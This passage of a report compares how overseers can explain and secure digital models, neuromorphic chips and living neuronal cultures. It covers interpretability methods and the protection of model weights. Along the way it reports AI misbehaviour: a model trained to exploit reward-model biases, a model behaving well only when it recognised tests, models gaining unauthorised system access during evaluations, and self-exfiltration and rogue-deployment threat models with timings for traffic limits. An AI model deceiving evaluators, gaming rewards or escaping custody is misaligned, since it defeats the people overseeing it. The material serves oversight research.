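Organoids are harder to record from because they have depth. Experimenters can push a probe into the tissue, but most such probes were made for the brains of living animals. The Neuropixels 2.0 probe has four shanks, each 10 millimetres long with 1,280 electrodes, and records from 384 channels at a time. The shanks are 250 micrometres apart, so together they span 750 micrometres, which is too wide for the organoids of Smirnova and colleagues, which measure less than 500 micrometres. The probe would fit better in an organoid of several millimetres, but it would still damage tissue as it went in.

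Flexible probes cause less damage. Schröter and colleagues cite one that recorded up to 1,000 neurons per cubic millimetre of brain, in some experiments for almost ten months. An organoid half a millimetre across can contain up to 100,000 cells, and a probe recording at that density would pick up about 65 of them.

Electron microscopy can map every connection in a piece of tissue, but it destroys the tissue. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into very thin slices and photograph each one, and software and people trace the neurons across the images. The fly brain that Wang, Theilman and colleagues simulated came from such a map, with 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A CL1 culture has a similar number of neurons, so mapping one might be feasible, though it would be a very large project. An overseer could map a sibling culture, or the original after its working life has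 ended.

The table compares the methods. The figures for imaging are rough and vary with the microscope and the tissue.

| Method | Recorded at once | Time resolution | Depth | Effect on the tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CL1 electrode array | about 60 channels | under 1 ms | cells near the electrodes | very little |
| High-density array | 33,840 channels | 0.014 ms | cells near the electrodes | some heat |
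| Microhole array | up to 4,096 channels | about 1 ms or better | cells on the electrodes | opens cell membranes |
| Calcium imaging | hundreds to thousands of cells | about 100 ms | up to about 1 mm | light damage, added protein |
| Voltage imaging | tens to hundreds of cells | about 1 ms | a few tenths of a millimetre | light damage, added protein |
| Neuropixels 2.0 probe | 384 channels | under 0.1 ms | up to 10 mm | damage along each shank |
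| Electron microscopy | every cell in the sample | a single moment | whole sample | destroys it |

### Synaptic strengths

None of these methods directly measures the strength of every connection in a living culture. Even the fly map does not include connection strengths, so the simulation used the number of connections between two neurons as a proxy for the strength of their link.

Experimenters can measure the strengths of connections between neurons a few at a time. In *Rapid learning of neural circuitry from holographic ensemble stimulation*, researchers used light to activate possible sending neurons in brain slices, ten at once, and measured the resulting currents in a receiving neuron. They tested 2,619 candidates in 14 experiments, an average of 187 per experiment. A culture of 200,000 neurons has 40 billion possible sender–receiver pairs, so testing them all at that rate would take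 more than 200 million experiments.

Connection strengths in the culture would change long before an overseer finished testing them, and the stimulation used in the tests could itself change them. Schröter and colleagues describe an experiment in which stimulation timed to the neurons' own spikes appeared to strengthen some connections and weaken others.

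## Explaining what the internal state does

An overseer who can read every number in a digital model still has to work out what the numbers do, which the field of interpretability tries to explain. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, writes of such models in its *Transformer Circuits Thread* that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

Behavioural tests cannot fully replace explaining a system's internal state, because two systems can give the same answers for different reasons. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) lists questions an overseer would like to ask. These include whether a model has an objective it would not disclose, and whether its written reasoning produces its answer or only justifies one it had already reached.

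### Tracing one answer

Individual neurons in a language model are hard to label because most respond to several unrelated things. This is probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many neurons. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) therefore translates neurons into "features", which more often correspond to a single concept, and draws an attribution graph of how the features influence each other.

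They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. In one example, the model had to complete the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly answered "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then found the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. The researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a replacement network in which 30 million features do the work of the neurons. Only a few features are active at any moment.
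2. They ran the sentence through both networks and added the differences back in as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also copied the original model's attention patterns, which determine what information passes from earlier words to later ones.
3. They calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the later ones and removed the weak links.
4. They labelled the remaining features by looking at other texts that activate them, and grouped related features by hand.
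5. They changed the features inside the original model and checked whether its answer changed as the graph predicted.

With the attention patterns fixed, the influences in step 3 add up. In simplified form, the input to feature j is

h<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>ij</sub>a<sub>i</sub> + e<sub>j</sub>

where a<sub>i</sub> is the activity of an earlier feature, w<sub>ij</sub> the strength of its link to j, and e<sub>j</sub> the contribution of the error nodes. To take invented numbers, suppose "Texas" has an activity of 3 and a link of 0.4 to "say Austin", while "say a capital" has an activity of 2 and a link of 0.5. They contribute 1.2 and 1.0. If the error nodes add 0.3, "Texas" supplies almost half of the total.

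The graph for the Dallas sentence contained both the two-step route through Texas and a parallel shortcut. But the graph describes the replacement network, so the evidence about Claude itself comes from step 5. The researchers suppressed a group of features by setting its activity to a negative multiple of the normal level.

| Change to the model | Effect on other features | Answer |
|---|---|---|
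| None | – | Austin |
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken, "say a capital" hardly changes | other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken, "Texas" hardly changes | – |
| Suppress "say a capital" | – | words that are not capitals |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | – | Sacramento |

The swap is the most convincing test. The researchers took the California features from a similar sentence about Oakland and put them in the middle of the process, and the model produced Sacramento. It would not have done so if it had only memorised a sentence about Dallas.

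Some of the other checks are weaker than they look because the technique holds part of the network at chosen values, so certain internal effects match the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final answer.

### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published come from these successes, and even in these cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

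The method also takes a lot of human time, since a trained person usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph and longer to check it. Each graph explains the choice of a single token, so understanding a 1,000-token answer at an hour and a half per graph would take 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work.

Automation can shorten the labelling. The post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* applies an automatic procedure to two graphs about capitals. Its simplified graphs scored 0.83 for completeness, which means roughly that features and input words, rather than error nodes, supplied 83% of the influence on the nodes that mattered. They scored only 0.53 for replacement, the share of influence that runs from the prompt to the answer without passing through an error node. The second score is lower because one unexplained step interrupts a whole path. Nearly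 half of the influence passed through at least one such step, even for the kind of question that the method handles best.

Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would probably miss important safety problems, so a clean result should change an overseer's opinion very little. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a probability p that a model is dangerous, and an examination would reveal the danger with probability c and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the probability is

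p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

If p is 10% and c is 25%, the probability falls only to 7.7%. An examination that caught 90% of dangerous models would reduce it to 1.1%. The 25% is only an illustration, because a method that explains a quarter of prompts may catch more or less than a quarter of dangerous models.

Positive findings are more useful. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model trained to have a hidden goal, which was to exploit the biases of the program that scored its answers. They expected features for these biases to be active only where the biases were relevant, but found them active in every conversation between a user and the model. An auditor could look for other features that are always active.

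### From complete explanations to specific questions

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in 2025 that interpretability was on the right track but lagged behind AI as a whole. Since then, two leading laboratories have moved away from trying to explain entire models. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to practical safety problems on which it could measure progress. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes the team's admission that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as carrying out long tasks as an agent.

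Anthropic made a similar change during 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of neural networks and now favours work that could help with safety within 18 months. One reason is that overseers may soon learn less from a model's written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that Anthropic needs to explain incidents in which its models did things they should not have.

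One of the newer methods turns internal activity into ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with three copies of a model. They leave one copy unchanged and record its activations. They train another copy to describe each activation in words, and the third to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. If the reconstruction is close to the original, the description must have preserved much of the information. Their measure is

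FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the activations)

A description that conveyed nothing would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The system typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 after preliminary training on summaries of text. The finished versions scored 0.6 to 0.8, so their descriptions still missed 20% to 40% of the variation.

The method helped researchers find a defect in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was Russian, well before any Russian appeared in the answer. The question mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed this to champagne. The descriptions led them to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the questions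 into English but left the answers in the original language. An overseer needs this kind of explanation most because it identifies a cause that the developer can correct.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also tests the method on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a planted hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Without access to the training data, an automated auditor found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts when it could use the method's descriptions, and in less than 3% with other interpretability tools.

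This is a clear improvement, but the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. If each attempt independently had a 13% chance of being correct, ten attempts would have a 75% chance of including a correct answer. But attempts with the same tool would probably share some mistakes, and the overseer would still have to recognise the correct answer among the wrong ones.

The descriptions can be false. They sometimes mention details that never appeared in the conversation, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the general theme is usually right. The critique *how robust are natural language autoencoders* argues that the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this and check important findings by other means. In one check, they edited a description of a half-finished poem,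 changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and adjusting related words, then used the edited description to alter the model's activations. The model changed its rhyme to match about half the time.

Cost is another limit. Each description takes hundreds of tokens. At 200 each, describing one activation for each of the 130 billion tokens in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run would take 26 trillion tokens. This would cost $1.3 billion at GPT-6 Astra's list price, compared with $6.5 million for the original text.

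Overseers can use cheaper methods for questions they already know how to ask. A probe is a simple formula that calculates a score from a model's activations, for example

score = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations and w and b come from training on labelled examples. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in a task instead of doing it properly. Probes are fast enough to run while a model works, but they detect only the kinds of behaviour that their training examples represent.

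The Jacobian lens also takes fairly little compute. It estimates which concepts the model is representing partway through its calculation, using derivatives averaged over many pieces of text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improve it by grouping similar activations and largely discarding groups that give poor readings. Their version found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, though they present the work as preliminary.

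Interpretability can also make behavioural tests more reliable. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in alignment tests partly because it recognised them as tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by a DeepMind team, reports that Anthropic's researchers suppressed this recognition inside the model, and misbehaviour then appeared at a rate of roughly 8%. The researchers had to be able to change the model's activations, but they did not need a full explanation of the model.

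### A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

Methods of explanation are difficult to test on language models because nobody knows what a complete explanation of one would look like. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by applying the methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers already understood. The chip was the MOS 6502, which powered the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Other researchers had photographed it under a microscope and turned the images into a complete wiring diagram of its 3,510 transistors. A simulation based on this diagram could run *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second on the state of every transistor and wire.

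Neuroscientists often study what happens when an animal loses part of its brain. Jonas and Kording did the equivalent by disabling transistors one at a time and checking whether each game would still start. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of another 1,565 made no difference. The other 385 transistors each affected one or two games. These perform basic operations, such as parts of an addition, that some games need and others do not, though a careless observer might conclude that some of them were "*Donkey Kong* transistors".

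An analysis of the wiring was also misleading. An algorithm sorted the transistors into several types according to their connections, although the chip physically has only one type. The groups reflected some real differences in function, such as one that contained the transistors that hold stored values, but they did not reveal how the chip works. The chip reads an instruction from memory, carries it out on numbers held in small stores called registers, and moves on to the next instruction. Jonas and Kording also tried methods based on the activity of single transistors and of the whole chip, and none of them revealed this process either.

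The result suggests that adding more electrodes may not be enough to explain living tissue. Jonas and Kording had a complete wiring diagram and a complete recording, neither of which anyone has for a trained culture. They also had unlimited copies of the processor. They removed each transistor in turn for each game, which took 10,530 runs, and every run could start from the same state. Removing each neuron in turn from a culture of 200,000 would require 200,000 identical cultures.

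One reply to the paper is that the chip is a poor stand-in for a brain. The games are programs stored in memory, so the processor's transistors could not have contained *Donkey Kong*. In a culture or a trained network, the connections themselves hold what the system has learned, so damaging them may be more informative. Engineers also have a special understanding of a chip because, as *Hierarchies of description enable understanding of cognitive phenomena* notes, they designed it to do particular things and can change what it does by altering the design. Nobody designed the connections of a brain or the weights of a language model.

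Another reply is that better methods would get better results. Jonas and Kording themselves say only that many approaches fail "when used naïvely". They suggest that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation instead of playing a whole game. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* proposes identifying a system's modules, describing each one and combining the descriptions, but adds that nobody knows whether the brain has modules that fit together so neatly. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, had already argued that making sense of data requires a theory of mechanism. Subutai, in *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?*, agrees with Jonas and Kording's conclusion but complains that they offer no good alternative.

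The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?* is more optimistic, arguing that neuroscientists have decades of experience with tangled networks and could help verify AI systems. The work on attribution graphs gives this some support. Lindsey and colleagues also disabled parts of a system, but they studied one question at a time and used features as their units instead of single neurons. With these changes, a method much like the one that failed on the microprocessor sometimes succeeded on a language model. Nobody knows the right units for a neuronal culture, and finding them the same way would be hard, because training a network of features takes an enormous number of recorded activations and cultures respond slowly.

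### Spiking networks

Neuromorphic chips often run spiking networks, in which a neuron sends a signal, or spike, only when its internal voltage reaches a threshold. On a digital chip such as Loihi 2, an overseer can simulate the network accurately enough to change parts of it and compare the results, but calculating which inputs caused a spike is difficult.

Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 1 and receives three simultaneous signals of 0.6. They total 1.8, so it fires. It would still fire if any one signal were weakened or removed, because the other two add up to 1.2. An overseer who tested one input at a time would therefore conclude that none of them mattered. The overseer would have to test pairs, which quickly becomes impractical. Even the 3,510 transistors of the MOS 6502 form more than six million pairs.

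Engineers face a similar problem when they train spiking networks, because the usual training methods need outputs that change gradually. They often replace the sudden threshold with a smooth curve during the training calculation. An overseer could do the same when tracing influences, but this would create an approximate replacement model, much like the one behind an attribution graph. It would need the same kind of checking.

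The timing of signals also affects whether the neuron fires. Suppose its voltage halves at each time step and it receives two signals of 0.7. If they arrive one step apart, the voltage reaches 0.35 + 0.7 = 1.05 and the neuron fires. If they arrive two steps apart, the voltage reaches only 0.875 and the neuron does not fire. A method that counted spikes without recording when they arrived would not distinguish the two cases. Features in a spiking network may therefore have to describe patterns over time, which gives the overseer many more possibilities to consider.

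In many spiking networks, only a small share of neurons is active at any moment. This could make their internal state easier to explain, because there are fewer influences to trace. But an active neuron can still respond to several unrelated things, as in a language model.

Analog chips add random variation. When Kaiser and colleagues repeated an experiment on BrainScaleS-2 with identical settings, the spike times drifted apart, so an overseer who changes something and sees a different result can't be sure that the change caused it. To find out, an overseer can compare averages over many runs. An 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the standard deviation between runs requires about 64 runs with the change and 64 without, which is easy on a chip where a run takes milliseconds. But spiking networks have not approached the abilities of large language models, so we can only extrapolate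 how hard it would be to explain a highly capable one.

### How cultures change as they learn

Researchers can explain some of what happens when a living culture learns, mostly in terms of chemistry and average responses. The review by Yaron and colleagues describes experiments in which strong local stimulation strengthened some pathways between neurons and weakened others. Researchers later found that stimulating one small area left more effective long-term traces than stimulating the whole culture, and that these traces depended on NMDA receptors, which the drug APV blocks.

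Some of the changes would be easy for an overseer to miss. Cultures have a "fading memory", which lasts as long as activity keeps circulating, and a "hidden memory", which remains in the strength of connections after the activity has stopped. An overseer who only recorded a culture's activity would not see the hidden memory until a new stimulus revealed it. In another experiment, the way spikes travelled along neurons changed even though researchers had blocked communication at the synapses, the junctions between cells, so a complete list of synaptic strengths would leave out part of what a culture had learned.

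Researchers have also proposed more general explanations. Kern and Chao, for example, built a computer model to explain why neuronal cultures respond more strongly to a rare stimulus than to a repeated one. In the model, synapses weaken with frequent use, and neurons become harder to excite after they have been active. Repetition therefore weakens the response to the familiar stimulus, while the pathways for the rare one stay responsive. Together, the two mechanisms produce a stronger effect than either would alone. The model reproduces the result seen in cultures, but this shows only that these mechanisms could be responsible for it.

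Isomura and colleagues tested an explanation based on what the neurons compute. They stimulated cultures with mixtures of two hidden signals, and over time some neurons came to respond mainly to one signal or the other. The researchers interpret this as Bayesian inference, in which the network combines its existing expectations with new evidence about the signals. Drugs that made the neurons more or less excitable changed the responses in the way that altering the network's initial expectations would.

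This work is good evidence that researchers can explain something about a culture without a map of its connections, but it doesn't go as far as an overseer would need. The experimenters designed the stimuli around a known problem and could compare the neurons' responses with a known solution. An overseer of a capable living system would often not know which problem the system was solving.

Limited recordings can also suggest wrong explanations. Many researchers think that mature cultures settle into a "critical" state that is especially good for processing information. The usual evidence is that bursts of activity come in all sizes, and that those sizes follow a power law. But Yaron and colleagues cite work showing that this pattern can appear in a network that is not critical, because each electrode picks up several neurons.

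### Whether access or understanding is the bottleneck

If access is the main obstacle to explaining these systems, digital models have a decisive advantage. Researchers could replace Texas with California in a model's activations because they could read the activations, change them exactly and run the same sentence again. Training the system that describes activations in words required two extra copies of the model and many recorded activations. None of this is possible with a neuronal culture, and only part of it is possible with an analog chip.

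But if understanding is the main obstacle, the advantage is smaller than it looks. Researchers have complete access to the language models they build but still cannot explain most of what those models do. Jonas and Kording's study suggests that perfect data are of limited use without a good idea of what to look for.

Both arguments can be right, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose an overseer can explain a behaviour only after recording the part of the system that produces it, and that the available methods then succeed a quarter of the time. With a digital model, the overseer can record everything and explains 25% of behaviours. If a culture's electrodes have a 1% chance of covering the relevant neurons, the figure is 0.25%. The overseer explains a hundred times as large a share of the digital model's behaviour, but still can't explain three-quarters of it. The estimate for the culture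 may be too high, because it assumes that methods for living tissue work as well as those for language models. It may also be too low, because many neurons may share a behaviour, and then a small sample could be enough.

A language model is hard to explain partly because it has so many abilities, while a culture that plays a simple game has very few, so it is fairer to compare systems that do the same task. Zhou and colleagues' digital network for the navigation game had only eight units in its hidden layer, and an overseer could examine all of its weights by hand. Nobody can yet explain a culture that plays the same game in similar detail. For equally capable systems, the digital advantage is probably larger than the results from language models suggest.

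Access to the internal state also becomes more valuable as methods improve. An overseer who has stored a model's weights and inputs can re-examine an old incident with a technique that did not exist at the time. Once the cells in a culture have changed or died, only the old recordings remain.

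## Preventing theft and escape

The stored weights that let an overseer re-examine an old incident are also worth stealing. An operator can lose a system's abilities in three ways:

- an outsider takes the weights
- the system sends its own weights elsewhere, which AI companies call self-exfiltration
- someone trains another system to imitate its outputs, so the abilities leave even though the weights stay

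### Limits on outgoing traffic

The American research organisation RAND (2024) concentrates on protecting weights because they hold the result of everything a developer puts into training. It cites a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4 and a cost of less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens with a trained model, so a thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model.

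The weights of the largest models take up terabytes, which helps the defender. Sending S bytes over a connection that carries r bits a second takes

t = 8S/r

seconds. One terabyte is 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits, so it takes 800 seconds at 10 gigabits a second and 800,000 seconds at 10 megabits. The table gives the times for this and for some smaller files.

| What leaves | Size | At 10 gigabits a second | At 10 megabits a second |
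|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a large language model | 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 9 days |
| One day of raw recordings from a neuronal culture, 60 channels | 130 gigabytes | under 2 minutes | 29 hours |
| A billion tokens of text | 4 gigabytes | 3 seconds | 53 minutes |
| Entire connection memory of a Loihi 2 chip | 16 megabytes | 0.01 seconds | 13 seconds |

If staff noticed the theft after a day, a thief copying at the slower rate would have only 11% of the terabyte. At the faster rate, the thief could have the whole file before anyone checked the alarm.

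Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. They restrict how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights, and security systems can block unusual traffic. Anthropic called the limits preliminary and expected to lower them until a thief would find it very difficult to get the weights out unnoticed, even after breaking into much of the rest of the system. Setting the limits also required the company to learn what data normally leaves its network.

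An operator cannot set the limit on outgoing data below what it needs to send. OpenAI's agents on the Navier–Stokes problem wrote about 410,000 tokens a second, which is 13 megabits a second at four bytes per token. A public service with millions of users sends far more. A low limit is easier to keep if the computers that hold the weights send only text over the limited connection and use a separate one for everything else, such as backups.

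Network limits also do not stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building on a storage device, so Anthropic requires two people to authorise any access to them. Most work does not require reading out the whole weights file, so RAND recommends interfaces that let staff use a model without being able to do so.

### How well the laboratories protect their weights

RAND's report defines five levels of security. It covers 38 kinds of attack and draws partly on interviews with 32 experts, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that level 1 keeps out amateurs and level 3 cybercrime groups. Level 5 is for a developer that a state has made a priority target. In 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* offered a first set of requirements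 for level 5.

In December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both companies are at or just below level 3, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below it. The ratings come from two unnamed people, and Anthropic objects that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems.

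There is less doubt that both fall short of level 4, the lowest level meant for state-backed attackers. According to Faisal, Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that its security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 was not good enough. It described sophisticated insiders, and states using previously unknown attack methods, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and said no leading developer could withstand them. Yet the blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's policy names level 4 in its recommendations for the industry.

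A laboratory's security also depends on whoever runs its data centres. The post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a company renting computers from a cloud provider cannot be more secure than the provider. Anthropic staff dispute this.

### Models that might send out their own weights

A limit on outgoing traffic slows a model trying to copy its weights elsewhere as much as it slows a thief. The model would also need somewhere to run. Holding a terabyte of weights in memory would take 13 Nvidia H100 processors, at 80 gigabytes each, and running the model would take additional memory. A model also doesn't normally need permission to read its own weights file, because a separate program loads it.

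In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists self-exfiltration among eight ways a model could cause a catastrophe. Another is "rogue internal deployment", in which a copy runs without permission inside the developer's own data centre. Traffic limits would not reveal such a copy, because it stays inside the data centre. To detect it, the operator would have to track what every processor is running.

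thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, summarises the company's reasons for thinking the danger is low. Its models are poor at reasoning without writing the steps down, so a model that planned to escape would probably reveal the plan at some point. Anthropic also expects that it would detect an escape and limit the damage. thezvi is unconvinced that the company could reliably stop future models. He points out that Anthropic did not notice that models in one of its tests had unintended internet access until a later review uncovered it.

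This objection is serious because the case for low risk depends on noticing problems. That case also relies on models' written reasoning, which may soon reveal less than it does now. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low rather than very low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

### Released weights and copied abilities

A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot recall them. Taking the file off a website does not delete the copies that people have already downloaded, and anyone who keeps one can make identical copies for everyone else. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but people can ignore it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) describes these risks at a time when China's developers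 are embracing open release.

RAND therefore sees no value in guarding particular copies of a public model. A leak has the same result as a release, and according to RAND, at least one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly by 2024.

Even if a developer keeps a model's weights secret, others may copy some of its abilities through distillation. In September 2026, three US security agencies warned that six AI companies based in China had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused Moonshot and DeepSeek, among others, of copying its models.

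Traffic limits are almost useless against distillation, because it relies on the same outputs that customers pay for. A billion tokens of text take up 4 gigabytes, 250 times less than the terabyte of weights. An operator can instead limit how much each customer may request and look for groups of accounts that behave alike. It can also withhold the information that would be most useful to an imitator. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, describes distillation as an attempt to capture a model's reasoning as well as its outputs, so hiding the full reasoning makes imitation harder. But it also leaves honest customers and outside auditors with less to check.

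Knowledge of how to train a model can also leak. RAND explains in a later report that this knowledge is much harder to contain than a file of weights because it is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories.

### Chips that lock their weights

Weights stolen from a digital neuromorphic chip such as Loihi 2 work on any chip of the same type. The weight file is also so small that limiting network traffic gives almost no protection against theft.

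An analog chip that has learned on its own devices is somewhat protected against theft, because its settings compensate for the quirks of those devices. A thief who copied the settings to another chip would get a network that makes many errors.

Tying a network's weights to one chip doesn't reliably prevent theft. The network may still work fairly well on another chip if the weights are close to right, whereas well-encrypted data is unreadable without the exact key. Training a network to tolerate hardware errors also makes it more useful on a thief's chip. A thief with enough access to the original chip might recover the effective weights by probing it. If the operator loaded the weights from a file, the thief can steal the file instead.

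Engineers can build stronger locks on purpose. Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, distinguish soft locks, which make a model slower or less accurate on other hardware, from hard locks, which make it useless there. One soft lock uses pruning, which means setting some of the weights to zero. Only certain chips run heavily pruned networks faster. The researchers train the model to work well at one level of pruning, p<sub>1</sub>, and badly at another, p<sub>2</sub>, by minimising

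L(p<sub>1</sub>) + λ(ε − L(p<sub>2</sub>))<sup>2</sup>

where L is the model's error, ε is the large error they want at p<sub>2</sub>, and λ sets how much that goal counts. If ε is 5 and the error at p<sub>2</sub> is only 1, the second term adds 16λ. It disappears when the error reaches 5.

For a hard lock, the researchers derive a fingerprint from the physical behaviour of the authorised hardware and use it to scramble the weights. The hardware unscrambles them only while it runs the model. The table gives the researchers' ratings of how hard each lock is to break for someone who has the model but not the right hardware.

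| What the lock depends on | Effect on other hardware | Difficulty of breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Level of pruning | slower or less accurate | moderate, like retraining the model briefly |
| Number format | slower or less accurate | moderate, like retraining the model briefly |
| Clock cycles needed for repeated additions | useless | high |
| Rounding errors | useless | high |
| Random physical differences in memory cells | useless | infeasible |

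Some fingerprints identify a family of chips, and others identify a single device. The clock count, for example, was the same on Nvidia's RTX 3090 and RTX A6000. Clifford and colleagues stress that none of their locks provides security on its own.

The natural variation in analog memory can also supply a key. *Integrated Architecture for Neural Networks and Security Primitives using RRAM Crossbar* (2023) describes a crossbar of resistive memory that works as follows:

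1. The operator sends the crossbar a test signal, called a challenge, and records the response, which is different for every device.
2. The operator uses the response as a key to encrypt the weights.
3. The operator sends out the encrypted weights together with the challenge.
4. The crossbar answers the same challenge again, which recreates the key, and the device stores the decrypted weights in the crossbar.

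With this design, the operator keeps a master file and can still test and replace the model. A chip that is hard to copy only because it learned on its own devices has no master file, so its owner would find it as hard to copy as a thief would.

### Devices in users' hands

Locks are much weaker when the thief has the authorised device. Drones, cameras and health monitors often run their models locally, and low power use makes neuromorphic chips attractive for such devices. Anyone who steals such a device gets a working system without copying anything, and can study it for as long as they like. Clifford and colleagues did not design their locks to withstand an attacker who has the device.

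*Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026) points out that a lock may stop someone from running a copied file elsewhere but still let them recover usable weights or keep querying the device. The paper recommends planning for someone to eventually extract something. Designers should therefore ask what an attacker could learn from one captured device, how that would help them attack the others, and how the owner would detect an attack and recover from it.

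One useful defence is remote attestation, in which a device proves that it is running approved software before the operator sends it the key to the model. This lets the operator refuse the key to an altered device. A protected area of the processor can hold the key, but Oesch and colleagues warn that this isolation alone does not stop physical attacks.

Other protections have drawbacks. Splitting sensitive numbers into random parts, so that no single measurement reveals them, increased chip area and delay, taken together, about fivefold in one set of designs. Some devices erase their keys when they detect tampering, but an attacker can exploit this to disable a heart monitor by triggering the detector on purpose. On an analog chip that has learned by itself, erasing the weights might destroy the only copy.

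Oesch and colleagues also suggest giving each device a slightly different model, so that an attack developed on a captured one works less well on the rest. Analog chips that learn on their own would differ anyway. However, inputs that fool one model often fool others trained for the same task, and nobody knows how much this variety would protect a fleet. The overseer would also have to test many different systems.

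### Living systems

Nobody can send a neuronal culture over a network, so a thief would have to carry it away. This is possible with the CL1, which includes its own life support and draws only about 23 watts, so a one-kilowatt-hour battery could run it for almost two days. After that, the thief would have to keep the culture warm, fed and free of microbes, which may take daily work by hand. A culture lasts up to six months, so one stolen halfway through that period would have at most three months left.

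A thief could not copy a stolen culture either, and the owner would soon notice it was missing. A digital theft can go unnoticed for months because the original is still there. But the owner of a culture has no backup, so the laboratory's doors, staff and power supply deserve at least as much attention as its network.

The encoder, decoder, stimulation settings and recordings are much easier to steal, because they are ordinary files. The settings are so small that a traffic limit would not protect them. An operator should therefore encrypt all these files and restrict who can read them.

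Sometimes a thief needs only these files. In the Braille experiment, for example, the software could recognise most of the letters without the organoids. An operator therefore has to know how much of the skill is in the software and how much is in the neurons before deciding what to guard. By extrapolation, a capable living system would be much harder to steal than an equally capable digital one, but only if the neurons held most of its abilities.

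Remote access allows a culture to be damaged without being stolen. Cortical Labs sells the CL1 for use on site and also offers the Cortical Cloud, through which customers can run code on living neurons without their own laboratory. Stimulation can change a culture, so an intruder or a careless customer could damage what it has learned. Using a digital model normally leaves its weights unchanged. The operator of a valuable culture should give most remote users read-only access to recordings, and should log and limit stimulation by the rest.

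### Acting without leaving

A system that never leaves its operator's custody can still do harm through its outputs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) refers to three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. The models did this over an internet connection, without leaving their operator's custody.

Traffic limits help protect weights because weights are large, but a harmful action may need very little data. At 10 megabits a second, a terabyte takes about nine days to send, while a one-kilobyte payment order takes less than a millisecond. The operator must therefore also restrict what the system is allowed to do.

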